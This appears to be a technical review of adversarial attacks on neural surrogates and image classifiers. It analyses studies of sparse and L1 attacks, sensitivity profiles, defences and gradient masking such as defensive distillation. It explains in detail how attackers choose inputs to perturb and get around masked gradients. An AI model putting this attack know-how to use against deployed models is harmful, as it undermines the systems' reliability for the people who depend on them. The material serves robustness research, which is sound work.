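The correlation of 0.99 shows that the Jacobian and the search found the same few readings, but it shows almost nothing about whether their rankings agree on the rest. Two lists of 100 numbers would also have a correlation of about 0.99 if both jumped to about 1 at the same three places and contained unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at the other 97.

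Roy and colleagues treat POD-DeepONet's correlation of −0.47 as a sign that the search chose heat-flux readings at random after altering the one input that matters. Random choice is a reasonable explanation when the remaining inputs have no effect. However, two unrelated lists of 100 numbers would have a correlation beyond ±0.2 only about 5% of the time, so some systematic feature of the search probably contributed. This pattern has little bearing on security because none of those readings affects the output.

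### The two-factor explanation

Roy and colleagues explain the success rates by both the concentration and the magnitude of each model's sensitivity. In their account, POD-DeepONet has nearly all its sensitivity in one input, but its total sensitivity is too low to make it very vulnerable. S-DeepONet has moderate concentration and moderate magnitude. MIMONet and NOMAD are highly sensitive overall, but an attacker who changes one input reaches only about 1/32 of that sensitivity.

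The magnitudes above are mean column norms, which fall when a profile of a given length becomes more concentrated. A fairer comparison uses the length itself, which equals 102 times the mean divided by √d_eff. Roy and colleagues don't report these lengths. The values below are approximate because they are calculated from published averages over 50 input points, and the formula is exact only at each individual point.

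| Surrogate | Length of the profile | Possible range of the largest column norm |
|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 0.039 | 0.019–0.039 |
| NOMAD | 0.040 | 0.007–0.035 |
| MIMONet | 0.042 | 0.007–0.037 |

The lengths differ by a factor of 1.4, compared with almost 8 for the means. POD-DeepONet is therefore not a low-magnitude model for an attacker limited to one input. Its largest column norm may be the highest of the four, which would fit its lead in one-input attacks.

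The four figures are almost certainly means, although one of the study's tables labels them as profile lengths. If they were lengths, POD-DeepONet's largest norm would be at most 0.0003, and each other model's would be at least 0.00038. POD-DeepONet should then be the hardest to attack through one input, but it is the easiest.

The study also claims that its theory correctly ranks the models by vulnerability, with S-DeepONet the most vulnerable, MIMONet and NOMAD about equal, and POD-DeepONet the least vulnerable. But at three inputs, the setting used for that comparison, POD-DeepONet is the second most vulnerable. Its difference from NOMAD is within sampling error, but its difference from MIMONet isn't. It is the least vulnerable only at ten inputs. The theory's predictions are the words "low (capped)", "high" and "moderate", so they can't be compared numerically with the errors.

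### POD-DeepONet's ceiling

Success against POD-DeepONet levels off at about 30%, and no attack changes its output by more than 37%. Roy and colleagues attribute this to its low-rank output. The model can only combine a limited set of smooth patterns, which they say caps the error that an attack can cause. Their supporting bound is

relative change ≤ ε√k σ₁ / ‖g(x)‖₂

Here g is the part of the network that predicts the pattern weights, and σ₁ is the largest singular value of its Jacobian. The number of patterns doesn't appear in the inequality. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so combining them preserves lengths. The same inequality holds for any model if its full output and Jacobian replace those of g.

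Restricting the output to certain patterns limits the kind of change an attacker can cause, but not its size. For example, if a model has a single pattern whose weight is 1,000 times the first input, its output has rank one, but a small change in that input can still change the output greatly. The restriction is also weaker here than the proof suggests, because the model has 32 patterns for each of its four output fields, or 128 in total, which is more than its 102 inputs.

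The patterns can't explain the low d_eff either. They preserve lengths, so the full model's column norms equal those of g, and the concentration must arise before the model combines the patterns.

A simpler explanation for the ceiling is that one input dominates. With a d_eff of 1.02, the other 101 column norms add up to about 1% of the largest. Once the attacker has altered the dominant input, altering the others adds almost nothing to the attack, regardless of the output layer.

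The permitted range then lets that one input move at most one standard deviation if it starts at the mean, and about 2.7 if it starts at the edge of its range. Both inlet values are spread evenly over their ranges, so if the output changes in proportion to the move, a success rate of 24.5% means that only moves longer than 2.3 standard deviations pass the 30% threshold. The output would then change by 13% per standard deviation.

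This calculation uses only the success rate, so the other published figures for POD-DeepONet provide a check.

| Output change under attack | Calculated from the success rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.3% | 24.7% |
| Standard deviation | 6.5 points | 6.6 points |
| Maximum | 35.5% | 37.0% |

The reported figures pool attacks on 1 to 10 inputs, which should make little difference if only one input matters. The close match suggests that the limited range of one input sets the ceiling, and that a wider range would raise it.

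The same calculation for one-input attacks on the other surrogates gives 12.3% per standard deviation for S-DeepONet, 11.7% for MIMONet and 11.6% for NOMAD. These estimates are rougher because attacks on these models may alternate between the two inlet values. If they are about right, the four models' sensitivities to their most influential input differ by only 12%, although their success rates differ almost threefold. Many attacks end close to the 30% threshold, so a small difference in sensitivity moves many of them across it.

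If the largest column norms of MIMONet and NOMAD are about 10% below POD-DeepONet's, one input accounts for about two thirds of the length of each model's profile. A d_eff of 32 guarantees only that this share is at least 18%. Both models would then have one dominant input and a hundred weak ones, which d_eff does not reveal. That would explain why all the successful one-input attacks on them altered an inlet value.

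### The scale of the reported norms

If the column norms are lengths, as the definition of d_eff requires, they are too small to account for the attacks. For POD-DeepONet, a norm of 0.030 can produce a 13% change per standard deviation only if the whole output vector has a length of about 0.23. Its 15,908 values would then have a typical size of 0.002, which is implausible for fields rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

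One possible explanation is that the software averaged the squared changes over the outputs instead of adding them. This would divide every norm by √15,908, or about 126. The typical output value would then be 0.23, which is plausible. Roy and colleagues don't describe such a step.

Kobayashi and colleagues provide an independent check. They perturbed their MIMONet in random directions and divided the output change by the length of the perturbation. The 99th percentile of this ratio ranged from 0.37 to 1.02 across the four output fields. For the MIMONet that Roy and colleagues attacked, the published norms limit the ratio to 0.042 in any direction, to first order. If the norms were 126 times larger, a random direction would typically give a ratio of about 0.5. The two networks have different designs, so only the order of magnitude is comparable.

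Multiplying all the column norms by a common factor doesn't change d_eff or the comparisons between the surrogates. But it does change the theory's forecast of the error, which depends on the length of the profile relative to the output. Nobody can test that forecast from the published norms until their scale is known.

### Why three inputs are enough against S-DeepONet

The formula for perpendicular columns also does not easily explain S-DeepONet's jump from 17.1% to 94.5%. Successful attacks that changed only one heat-flux reading moved the output by 16.4% on average. Three equally influential readings would move it √3 times as far, or 28%, if their columns were perpendicular, and three times as far, or 49%, if their columns were parallel. Successful attacks that changed three readings, all of them heat flux, moved the output by 42.9%.

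This suggests that the columns for the last few readings point in similar directions. That is likely in S-DeepONet, because those readings all act through the same final state of the recurrent network. Curvature could also have contributed, as could averaging over only the successful attacks, which leaves out the weaker ones. The published average cosine of less than 0.05 doesn't rule out similar directions among these columns, because it covers all pairs of columns and the attack uses only a few.

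Roy and colleagues could test this with data they already have by reporting the cosines between the last three columns. If the columns are nearly parallel, d_eff understates the danger because it counts those readings separately even though their effects reinforce one another.

### What the attacker could change

Roy and colleagues present the attacks as physically plausible because every replacement value lies within one standard deviation of the training mean. For the heating curve, however, they use a single mean (12,588 W/m²) and standard deviation (6,303 W/m²) for all 100 readings. The curve is close to zero at both ends of the wall, so a value typical of the whole wall is far from normal there.

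The height of the curve ranges from 8,000 to 20,000 W/m², so if the readings are evenly spaced, the third from the end lies between about 500 and 1,300 W/m² in every simulation. The attack replaces it with a value between 6,285 and 18,891 W/m². Even the smallest permitted replacement is about five times the largest value at that position in the surrogate's training data.

The stated range of heights would give a mean of about 8,900 and a standard deviation of about 5,000, which don't quite match the published statistics. With either set of figures, the attacker can move a reading of zero by 2.8 to 3 standard deviations.

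This extra range affects which inputs the search chooses. In attacks on MIMONet and NOMAD, it favours readings at both ends of the wall, where the range is widest. In attacks on S-DeepONet, it favours only the far end, which supports the explanation based on that model's recurrent network. Roy and colleagues correlated the unweighted column norms. Weighting each norm by the permitted move might raise the correlations of 0.50 and 0.57 considerably.

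The training data also give very little information about how a surrogate should respond to a change in one reading. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (Howes, Ahmed and Alam, 2026) uses the same benchmark, again with a heating curve that varies only in height, so the readings vary in only one of 100 possible directions. The data therefore show the combined effect of the readings but not how much each one contributes.

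A surrogate's heat-flux column norms therefore depend largely on its architecture, random starting weights and training details. POD-DeepONet is an extreme case, since its predictions barely depend on the heating curve, yet its clean error is 1.52%, close to that of the others. If a model can predict this flow well without the curve, test accuracy does little to constrain how other models use the curve.

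The altered heating curves lie outside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of training inputs), although Roy and colleagues say they stay within it. Any weighted average of half sine waves of different heights is another half sine wave, which a curve with one spike is not. Roy and colleagues also argue that the attacks would pass a Mahalanobis test, which measures how unusual a combination of readings is. This argument fails because their calculation treats the readings as independent, when any nonzero reading determines all the others. A simple comparison with the expected curve would expose the spike.

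The claim is better supported for the inlet values, which vary independently in the data, so replacing one speed with another in the normal range produces an ordinary operating condition. The successful one-input attacks on three of the four surrogates all made this kind of change, so they are hard to detect from the inputs alone.

### What four models on one benchmark can establish

One model is enough to establish each of the experiment's two findings. The first is that a surrogate can be accurate on a test set and still change its output by a third or more when one input changes within its normal range. The second is one clear case, S-DeepONet, in which the column norms identified the readings that a derivative-free search would exploit.

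Testing the relationship between d_eff and vulnerability requires a comparison across models, but there are only four, and two of them have almost the same d_eff. If MIMONet and NOMAD are treated as tied, the success of one-input attacks falls as d_eff rises, in line with the theory. Four models would fit that pattern by chance about one time in 12. The pattern does not hold for attacks on three or more inputs.

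The experiment also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of a particular training run. Roy and colleagues repeated the attacks with five random seeds, but these controlled only the search, not the training of the surrogate. The standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was at most 2.8 percentage points. POD-DeepONet uses the same encoders as NOMAD, and nothing in its design requires it to ignore the heating curve, so another training run might produce a version that uses the curve and has a much higher d_eff.

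A stronger test would compare many trained copies of each architecture with different values of d_eff. It would use heating curves of varied shapes, so that the data constrain the effect of each reading, and record a numerical forecast for each attack before running it. Roy and colleagues list other physical systems, larger inputs and finer meshes as future work.

### The follow-up study of defences

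Roy and colleagues tested two defences on a simpler problem in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, their follow-up from April 2026. They trained a DeepONet to predict the solution of Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of fluid flow, from the starting velocity at 64 points. The attacker adds a smooth bump to the starting velocity curve and chooses the bump's position and height. The bump covers about 20 neighbouring points, so the attack isn't sparse.

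The first defence, active learning, searches for bumps that the current network handles badly. It runs the true simulation on the altered inputs, adds the results to the training data and trains the network further. The second defence passes the 64 inputs through a small network that compresses them to 32 numbers and expands them again before they reach the surrogate. This should remove sharp disturbances, although a learned share of the original input bypasses the compression.

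Every strategy was limited to 600 simulations. This study measured the error under attack by comparing the model's prediction with the true solution for the altered input, which the heat-exchanger study did not do.

| Training strategy | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps on 60% of inputs | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Compression layer | 2.59% | 2.64% |
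| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and compression | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The improvement is large, but its cause is uncertain. Active learning started with 50 simulations, added 20 per round and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) in each round. If each round continued from the previous weights, the network processed about eight times as many training examples as one trained for 200 epochs on all 600 simulations. Longer training alone might explain part of the gain, including the lower error on unaltered inputs.

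In the last row of the table, the average error is lower under attack (0.83%) than without one (1.21%). The attacker may choose a bump of height zero, so the worst error for a given input can't be lower than its error without an attack. Either the two averages come from different inputs, or the search missed the worst case. Roy and colleagues call the results preliminary. They come from single runs, and the final evaluation used the same kind of attack as the training.

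The follow-up repeats the d_eff values for the four heat-exchanger surrogates but doesn't test d_eff, because it never computes it for the Burgers network, before or after either defence. Column norms would be a poor guide to this attack, since a bump changes many inputs together and its effect depends on how their columns add up. The follow-up suggests that a lower d_eff might explain why the two defences work well together, whereas the heat-exchanger study recommended raising d_eff for robustness.

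## Whether sparse attacks on classifiers choose the steepest inputs

A derivative-free search on the surrogate S-DeepONet chose the heat-flux readings with the largest column norms. Image classifiers are a harder test because they have far more inputs, a sparse attacker can usually move a pixel across its whole range, and an attack succeeds only if the label changes.

### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

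Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed an early sparse attack that ranks pixels by their derivatives. The attacker chooses a target label, computes the Jacobian, and scores each pixel by how much brightening it would help. Let a_i be the derivative of the target class's output with respect to pixel i, and b_i the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs. Then

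score of pixel i = a_i × |b_i| if a_i > 0 and b_i < 0, and 0 otherwise

A pixel gets a nonzero score only if brightening it raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. The column norm doesn't depend on the direction of these changes. The table compares the score with the column norm for four inputs of a three-class classifier, where the current label is A and the attacker's target is B.

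| Input | Slope of A | Slope of B | Slope of C | Column norm | Score | Gain of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −7 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.1 |

Input 3 has the smallest column norm and the highest score. Input 1 has a large column norm but raises A and B equally. Brightening input 2 works against the attacker, although darkening it would help if it isn't already black. The score is also imperfect, since input 4 would close the gap between B and A about two and a half times as fast as input 3 but scores half as high. This happens because the score is a product of two factors and is small whenever either one is small.

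Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions, so their attack searches for pairs. It adds the two pixels' slopes and scores the sums. In their example, one pixel has a target slope of 5 and a total slope of 0.1 for the other classes, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel scores zero alone, but together their slopes are 4.5 and −5.9, for a score of about 27.

The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian at the altered image and repeats. It stops when it has changed 14.5% of the pixels or when the network gives the target label. It never restores a changed pixel.

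Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a small network that classified MNIST digits. They tried to make the network classify each of 30,000 images as each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

A version of the attack that darkens pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler explanation is that most pixels in these images are already black, so the attacker can't darken them however large their derivatives are. Weighting each column norm by how far the attacker can change that pixel in the needed direction would account for this.

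These results are good evidence that derivatives help an attacker choose pixels. They are weaker evidence that the Jacobian's column norms at the original image predict where the model can be attacked, because the attack uses signed slopes and recomputes them after changing each pair of pixels. An average successful attack needs to change about 16 pairs, and only the first is chosen using the Jacobian at the original image.

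Papernot and colleagues also used the first set of scores to predict which attacks would be hard. Their "adversarial distance" is the share of pixels, or in practice pixel pairs, with a score of zero. Averaged over 1,000 images, it followed roughly the same pattern across pairs of digits as the difficulty of the attacks. Images with many useful pixels were therefore easier to attack. A low d_eff indicates the opposite situation, in which a few inputs dominate. Both conditions can make a model easier to attack, because an attack that needs 32 pixels benefits from a wide choice, while an attack on one input needs only one very sensitive pixel.

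The method is limited to small images because it has to compare all pairs of inputs at every step. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, but an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input numbers has about 11 billion pairs. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, lists this amount of computation as an important limitation.

### Attacks that revise their choice of inputs

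Later attacks rely less on an initial ranking of inputs and more on revising the selection. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack reverses the order of the saliency map attack. It first finds a successful perturbation that may change every pixel, then repeatedly restores the pixel that contributes least and searches again with the rest. The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai chooses both a pixel and its new colour by differential evolution, the method that Roy and colleagues later applied to the heat-exchanger surrogates. Both this attack and Sparse-RS, which uses random search, need only the model's outputs.

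Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, returned to gradients but let the attack consider all the inputs throughout. Gradient descent can't minimise a count of changed inputs directly, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an input moves. Their attack, σ-zero, replaces it with a smooth approximation:

approximate count = sum of δ_i² / (δ_i² + 0.001)

An input that moves by 0.1 adds about 0.9 to this count, while one that moves by 0.01 adds about 0.1. After each gradient step, the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the classifier is wrong, so that fewer inputs stay changed, and lowers it while the classifier is right. An input that was reset can change again at a later step.

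Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 networks. The comparison doesn't include the saliency map attack, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack or the one-pixel attack. For five of the attacks, the table gives the median number of inputs changed and, in brackets, the share of images on which the attack succeeded with 24 or fewer changes. The first two networks were trained to resist attacks, and the third wasn't.

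| Attack | MNIST, 784 inputs | CIFAR-10, 3,072 inputs | ImageNet, 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 49 (3.8%) | 90 (16.3%) | 460 (35.4%) |
| Voting Folded Gaussian | 27 (43.6%) | 24 (51.1%) | 14 (57.9%) |
| Fast Minimum Norm | 29 (35.9%) | 26 (48.9%) | 12 (62.6%) |
| Brendel and Bethge, started from a misclassified image | 19 (67.1%) | 16 (66.0%) | 7 (77.5%) |
| σ-zero | 16 (83.8%) | 11 (76.5%) | 5 (82.6%) |

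Each colour channel counts as a separate input here, so recolouring one pixel can count as three changes. Even so, σ-zero needed to change a median of only five of the ImageNet network's 150,528 inputs.

Comparing the 16 inputs for σ-zero on MNIST with the 32 for the saliency map attack doesn't give a fair measure of progress. Papernot and colleagues tested the saliency map attack on an ordinary network and required a particular wrong label, while Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on a network trained to resist attacks and accepted any wrong label. The 16 is also a median, while the 32 is a mean.

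A fairer comparison is between σ-zero and PGD-L0, a form of projected gradient descent that keeps only the k largest changes after each step. Both can compute the same gradients, so any difference between them comes from how they search. Sparse-RS shows what an attacker can do without gradients. The attacks in the next table could change up to 24 inputs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 100 on ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues left PGD-L0 out of the ImageNet test because it took too much computation.

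| Network | PGD-L0 | Sparse-RS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 74.0% | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| MNIST, second network | 61.9% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.2% | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| ImageNet, undefended | – | 89.3% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, trained to resist attacks | – | 45.9% | 78.8% |

Random search beat PGD-L0 on all three smaller networks, with nearly twice the success rate on CIFAR-10. On the second MNIST network it even slightly beat σ-zero. Following the gradient and keeping the largest changes is therefore a poor way to choose a small set of inputs, even though the gradient contains useful information.

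Derivatives matter more as the number of inputs grows. Sparse-RS could query the model at most 2,000 times per image, which is enough to try many combinations of 784 inputs but few of 150,528. On the defended ImageNet network, σ-zero's success rate was 33 percentage points higher than Sparse-RS's. An attacker with many inputs to choose from needs derivatives to narrow the search, but has to revise its first choice of inputs as the image changes.

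### Inputs that matter only in combination

A ranking by derivatives can miss inputs that have no effect unless the attacker moves them together. Take the model

f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

At the origin, the slopes for inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 0.1, so the sensitivity profile is nonzero only for input 3, and d_eff is 1. But moving inputs 1 and 2 together, by 1 each, changes the output by 1, ten times as much as moving input 3 by 1.

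| Inputs moved | Each moved by 0.05 | Each moved by 0.1 | Each moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.0075 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The profile is correct only for steps smaller than 0.1. If a defender relied on it and protected input 3, an attacker with steps of 1 could still cause 91% of the maximum damage through the other two inputs.

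Inputs 1 and 2 each do nothing alone, so testing each input with a large step wouldn't reveal the problem. Scoring pairs by adding their slopes, as the saliency map attack does, wouldn't either, because both slopes are 0. Recomputing the Jacobian helps only after the attacker has moved one of the two inputs. At (1, 0, 0) the slope of input 2 is 1, the largest of the three, but an attacker looking at the original profile would have no reason to move there.

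An attacker can find the pair by starting from a random point near the origin and following the slopes. At (0.05, 0.05, 0), inputs 1 and 2 have slopes of 0.05, which grow as the attacker moves. A random search that changes two inputs at a time will also find the pair quickly, because there are only three pairs to try. With 784 inputs there are 306,936 pairs, so a single useful one would be much harder to find by chance.

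The missing information is in the second derivatives. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is 1 at the origin, so moving either input changes the slope with respect to the other. But a full table of second derivatives has d² entries for each output, and it can still miss an interaction. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) has all its derivatives equal to zero at the origin, but moving both inputs by 1 raises its output to 0.5.

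Interactions like these may explain PGD-L0's weak results. Another possible reason is that an input's slope can shrink as the attacker changes that input, so the inputs that look best for a small step aren't the best for a full one. Success rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Steering an attack towards steep inputs

A direct test of the prediction is to guide an attack towards the inputs with the largest derivatives and see whether it succeeds more often. *Don't Waste the Noise* ran this test in October 2026 on ten networks trained to resist attacks. For each location in the image, it took the absolute derivative of the correct class's logit, averaged over the three colour channels. The resulting map is a smoothed sensitivity profile for one logit, which the attack computed once, at the unaltered image.

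The attack then added a reward for changes at locations with above-average derivatives and a penalty for changes elsewhere. The limits on the perturbation stayed the same. Each input could typically change by up to 12/255, three times the permitted average. An attacker who used the full permitted average therefore had to change about a third of the inputs, which made this a test of dense attacks rather than sparse ones.

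Unguided attacks barely concentrated their changes in the steepest locations. The three standard attacks placed 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change in the steepest 10% of locations, close to the 10% that an even spread would give. Guidance raised this share to 19–30% and increased the attack success rate on every network, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points over the best standard attack.

The study then varied the map to find out where the gain came from, using one network for each dataset.

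| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Randomly shuffled map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Map with its ranking reversed | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Derivative map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A shuffled map has no information about which locations are steep, but it still raised the success rate by 4 to 5 points, so part of the benefit comes from spreading the change less evenly. The derivative map added another 5 to 10 points, and only this further gain supports the prediction.

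The success of guidance also shows that the inputs an attack changes may not be the ones the model is most sensitive to. The unguided version uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size, which probably explains why it spreads its changes evenly. Those changes would show almost no match with the sensitivity profile, even though following the profile would have made the attack stronger.

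On CIFAR-10, the success rate peaked at 20.6% with 28% of the change in the steepest locations, then fell to 14.7% when stronger guidance raised that share to 30%. The share can't rise much further, because filling the steepest 10% of locations to a typical cap of 12/255 uses only 30% of the budget. A version of APGD built for L1 budgets was also stronger than the guided attack in every comparison the study made, so derivatives at the original image aren't the best available guide.

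### How much L1 attacks need concentrated changes

Attackers with an L1 budget have the strongest reason to concentrate their changes on the inputs with the largest column norms. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how much less effective attacks are when they can't concentrate their changes. Shirian and Vadaei also wrote *Don't Waste the Noise*, so the two studies aren't independent.

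They ran three L1 attacks on each of six ordinary image classifiers, for 18 combinations. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the total change allowed across all inputs was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. They first let the attack change an input by any amount within its range, then tried six caps on the change per input, from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each combination, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

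All 18 combinations met this standard with a cap of 32/255 or less. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, and its largest single change fell by 80%. Shirian and colleagues also computed each perturbation's "effective support" by applying the formula for d_eff to the size of the changes instead of the column norms, and found that it nearly tripled.

The table shows four of the results for APGD-L1, a gradient attack designed for L1 budgets. The third column gives the smallest number of inputs needed to use the whole budget under the cap. Without a cap, the minimum is 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 20 on ImageNet.

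| Classifier | Chosen cap | Fewest inputs under the cap | Success without the cap | Success with the cap | Growth in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 64 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 2.5 times |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 510 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 11 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 1,275 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 8 times |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 4/255 | 1,275 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 7 times |

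Since a cap only restricts the attacker, the increases in the second and fourth rows mean the uncapped search missed some successful perturbations. On ViT-B/16, a looser cap of 32/255 raised the success rate to 78.8%, so 63.5% considerably underestimates what an uncapped attacker could achieve. Keeping 95% of the success rate is therefore less impressive when the original attack is weak than when it is the best possible one.

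The capped attacks spread their changes over more inputs than the uncapped attacks, even when the total change was the same. Shirian and colleagues took successful capped perturbations and reran the uncapped attack on the same images with the same total change. On ResNet-50, the uncapped perturbations had a median effective support of 215 inputs, compared with 1,770 for the capped ones. Both attacks changed the label on nearly all of these images.

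The attacker has to apply the cap from the start. On CIFAR-10, FMN-L1 succeeded about 92% of the time when it ran with a cap of 16/255, but only 3.8% of the time when it ran without the cap and its finished perturbations were clipped to that limit. Someone who tested only the clipped perturbations would wrongly conclude that the attack depended on a few large changes.

The linear forecast helps explain what these results imply for column norms. Suppose the attacker wants to reduce the correct class's lead over a rival, and each input has room to move by the full cap. The best first-order attack moves the steepest inputs to their caps until the budget runs out, and its effect is

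budget × average slope of the inputs it uses

On ResNet-50, the cap forces the attacker to change the 1,275 steepest inputs instead of the 20 steepest, which lowers the average slope. If slope were proportional to one over the square root of an input's rank, this would cut the effect to about 14% of its original size. Attack success fell by only 4 percentage points, so at least one of three explanations must hold. Slopes may fall with rank much more slowly than this, the original budget may have been much larger than the attack needed, or large changes to a few inputs may have less effect than their initial slopes predict.

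Some evidence suggests that the budget was generous. When Shirian and colleagues doubled it, the tightest acceptable cap became tighter in 10 of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight. A larger budget makes it easier to compensate for using less sensitive inputs. Distinguishing between the explanations would require the classifiers' sensitivity profiles, which they didn't measure.

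An L1 budget favors concentrated changes, so an attack may use a few inputs even when thousands of others would work almost as well. A diagnostic based on concentration should therefore not treat the inputs in one successful L1 attack as the only weak points. Protecting those inputs, or looking for unusually large changes to single pixels, would do little to defend an ordinary classifier against an attacker who adapts.

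Classifiers trained to resist attacks gave less consistent results. Shirian and colleagues tested two attacks on four such models. The median acceptable cap was 64/255, compared with 8/255 for ordinary classifiers, and in two of the eight attack-model pairs, APGD-L1 failed the 95% standard at every cap tested. The uncapped attacks succeeded on at most 21% of images, which suggests that the budget was barely enough even with the best choice of inputs. Concentration matters more when the budget is that tight, because the attacker has none left over for less sensitive inputs.

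## Small gradients in models that can still be attacked

A column norm close to zero shows that a tiny change to one input barely moves the output at one point. An attacker takes a step of finite size, and the model may be much steeper further along. For a smooth model and a straight path, the exact change in output is

f(x + δ) − f(x) = average of J(x + tδ)δ, for t from 0 to 1

The sensitivity profile uses only the Jacobian at t = 0, so an attack can succeed from a point where the Jacobian is small, as long as the average Jacobian along the path is large.

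### Curvature, saturation, jumps and ripples

The simplest cause is curvature. For a single output with gradient g, a better forecast than the linear one is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The model f(x) = 0.1x + 5x² has a slope of 0.1 and a second derivative of 10 at x = 0. For a step of 0.3, the slope predicts a rise of 0.03, but the true rise is 0.48. Curvature contributes more than the slope for any step longer than 0.02.

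If the second derivative along the path never exceeds B in size, the linearisation error is at most ½B‖δ‖², so halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter. But B is hard to find for a neural network, and the Hessian at the starting point sometimes gives no information about it. In a ReLU network, for example, every second derivative is zero within a linear piece, and the gradient changes only at the borders between pieces.

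Saturation is a second cause of small gradients. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is nearly flat when z is far from 0. If z = 20x − 10 and the input starts at x = 0, the slope with respect to x is only 0.0009.

| Step | Rise predicted by the slope | Prediction with the second-order term | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.3 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.018 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.50 |
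| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.010 | 1.00 |

A full step raises the output by about 1,100 times the linear forecast. Adding the second-order term doesn't fix the forecast, because the curvature is also tiny where the sigmoid is flat. Differentiating z instead of the output avoids the problem in this example, since z has a slope of 20 everywhere.

Jumps hide sensitivity more completely. If a program rounds its input to the nearest 0.1 and multiplies the result by 10, the slope of its output is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Yet moving the input from 0.02 to 0.06 raises the output from 0 to 1. A finite-difference estimate of the slope at 0.02 is 0 with a step of 0.01, but with a step of 0.1 it is 10, which matches the overall trend.

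Gradients can also be erratic. The function x + 0.1 sin(100x) rises by about 1 for each unit of x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 and passes through zero about 32 times per unit. An attacker who follows the gradient uphill in very small steps stops at a nearby local maximum and gains almost nothing.

Each of these models shows gradient masking if an attacker relies on its local slope, but the remedy depends on the cause. A longer step crosses ripples and jumps. If the output is saturated, the attacker needs to take the gradient of a different quantity.

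### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of masking was proposed as a defence, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, instead of on plain labels. During training, both networks divided their logits by a "temperature" T before the softmax. After training, the second network used a temperature of 1.

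Lowering the temperature to 1 after training makes the network extremely confident. Suppose the network trains at T = 100 and learns to give a rival class a probability of 0.7%. The softmax divides the logits by T, so the correct class's logit must lead the rival's by about 500 to give a scaled lead of 5. At a temperature of 1, the lead stays at 500, and the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷.

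Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. The loss gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the logits, p is the list of probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. When p equals y, the gradient is exactly zero however steep the logits are, so an attacker following the loss has no direction to move in.

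In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported that distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They introduced three attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried, whether or not the network had been distilled. These attacks compare logits directly, so the saturated softmax no longer blocks the gradient.

Hoffman and colleagues later found the same problem with distillation. Their distilled network looked robust to the fast gradient sign method and PGD, but was fragile when they computed the attack at a different temperature. They concluded that it couldn't be robust to white-box attacks and linked the result to the rounding problem that Carlini and Wagner had found.

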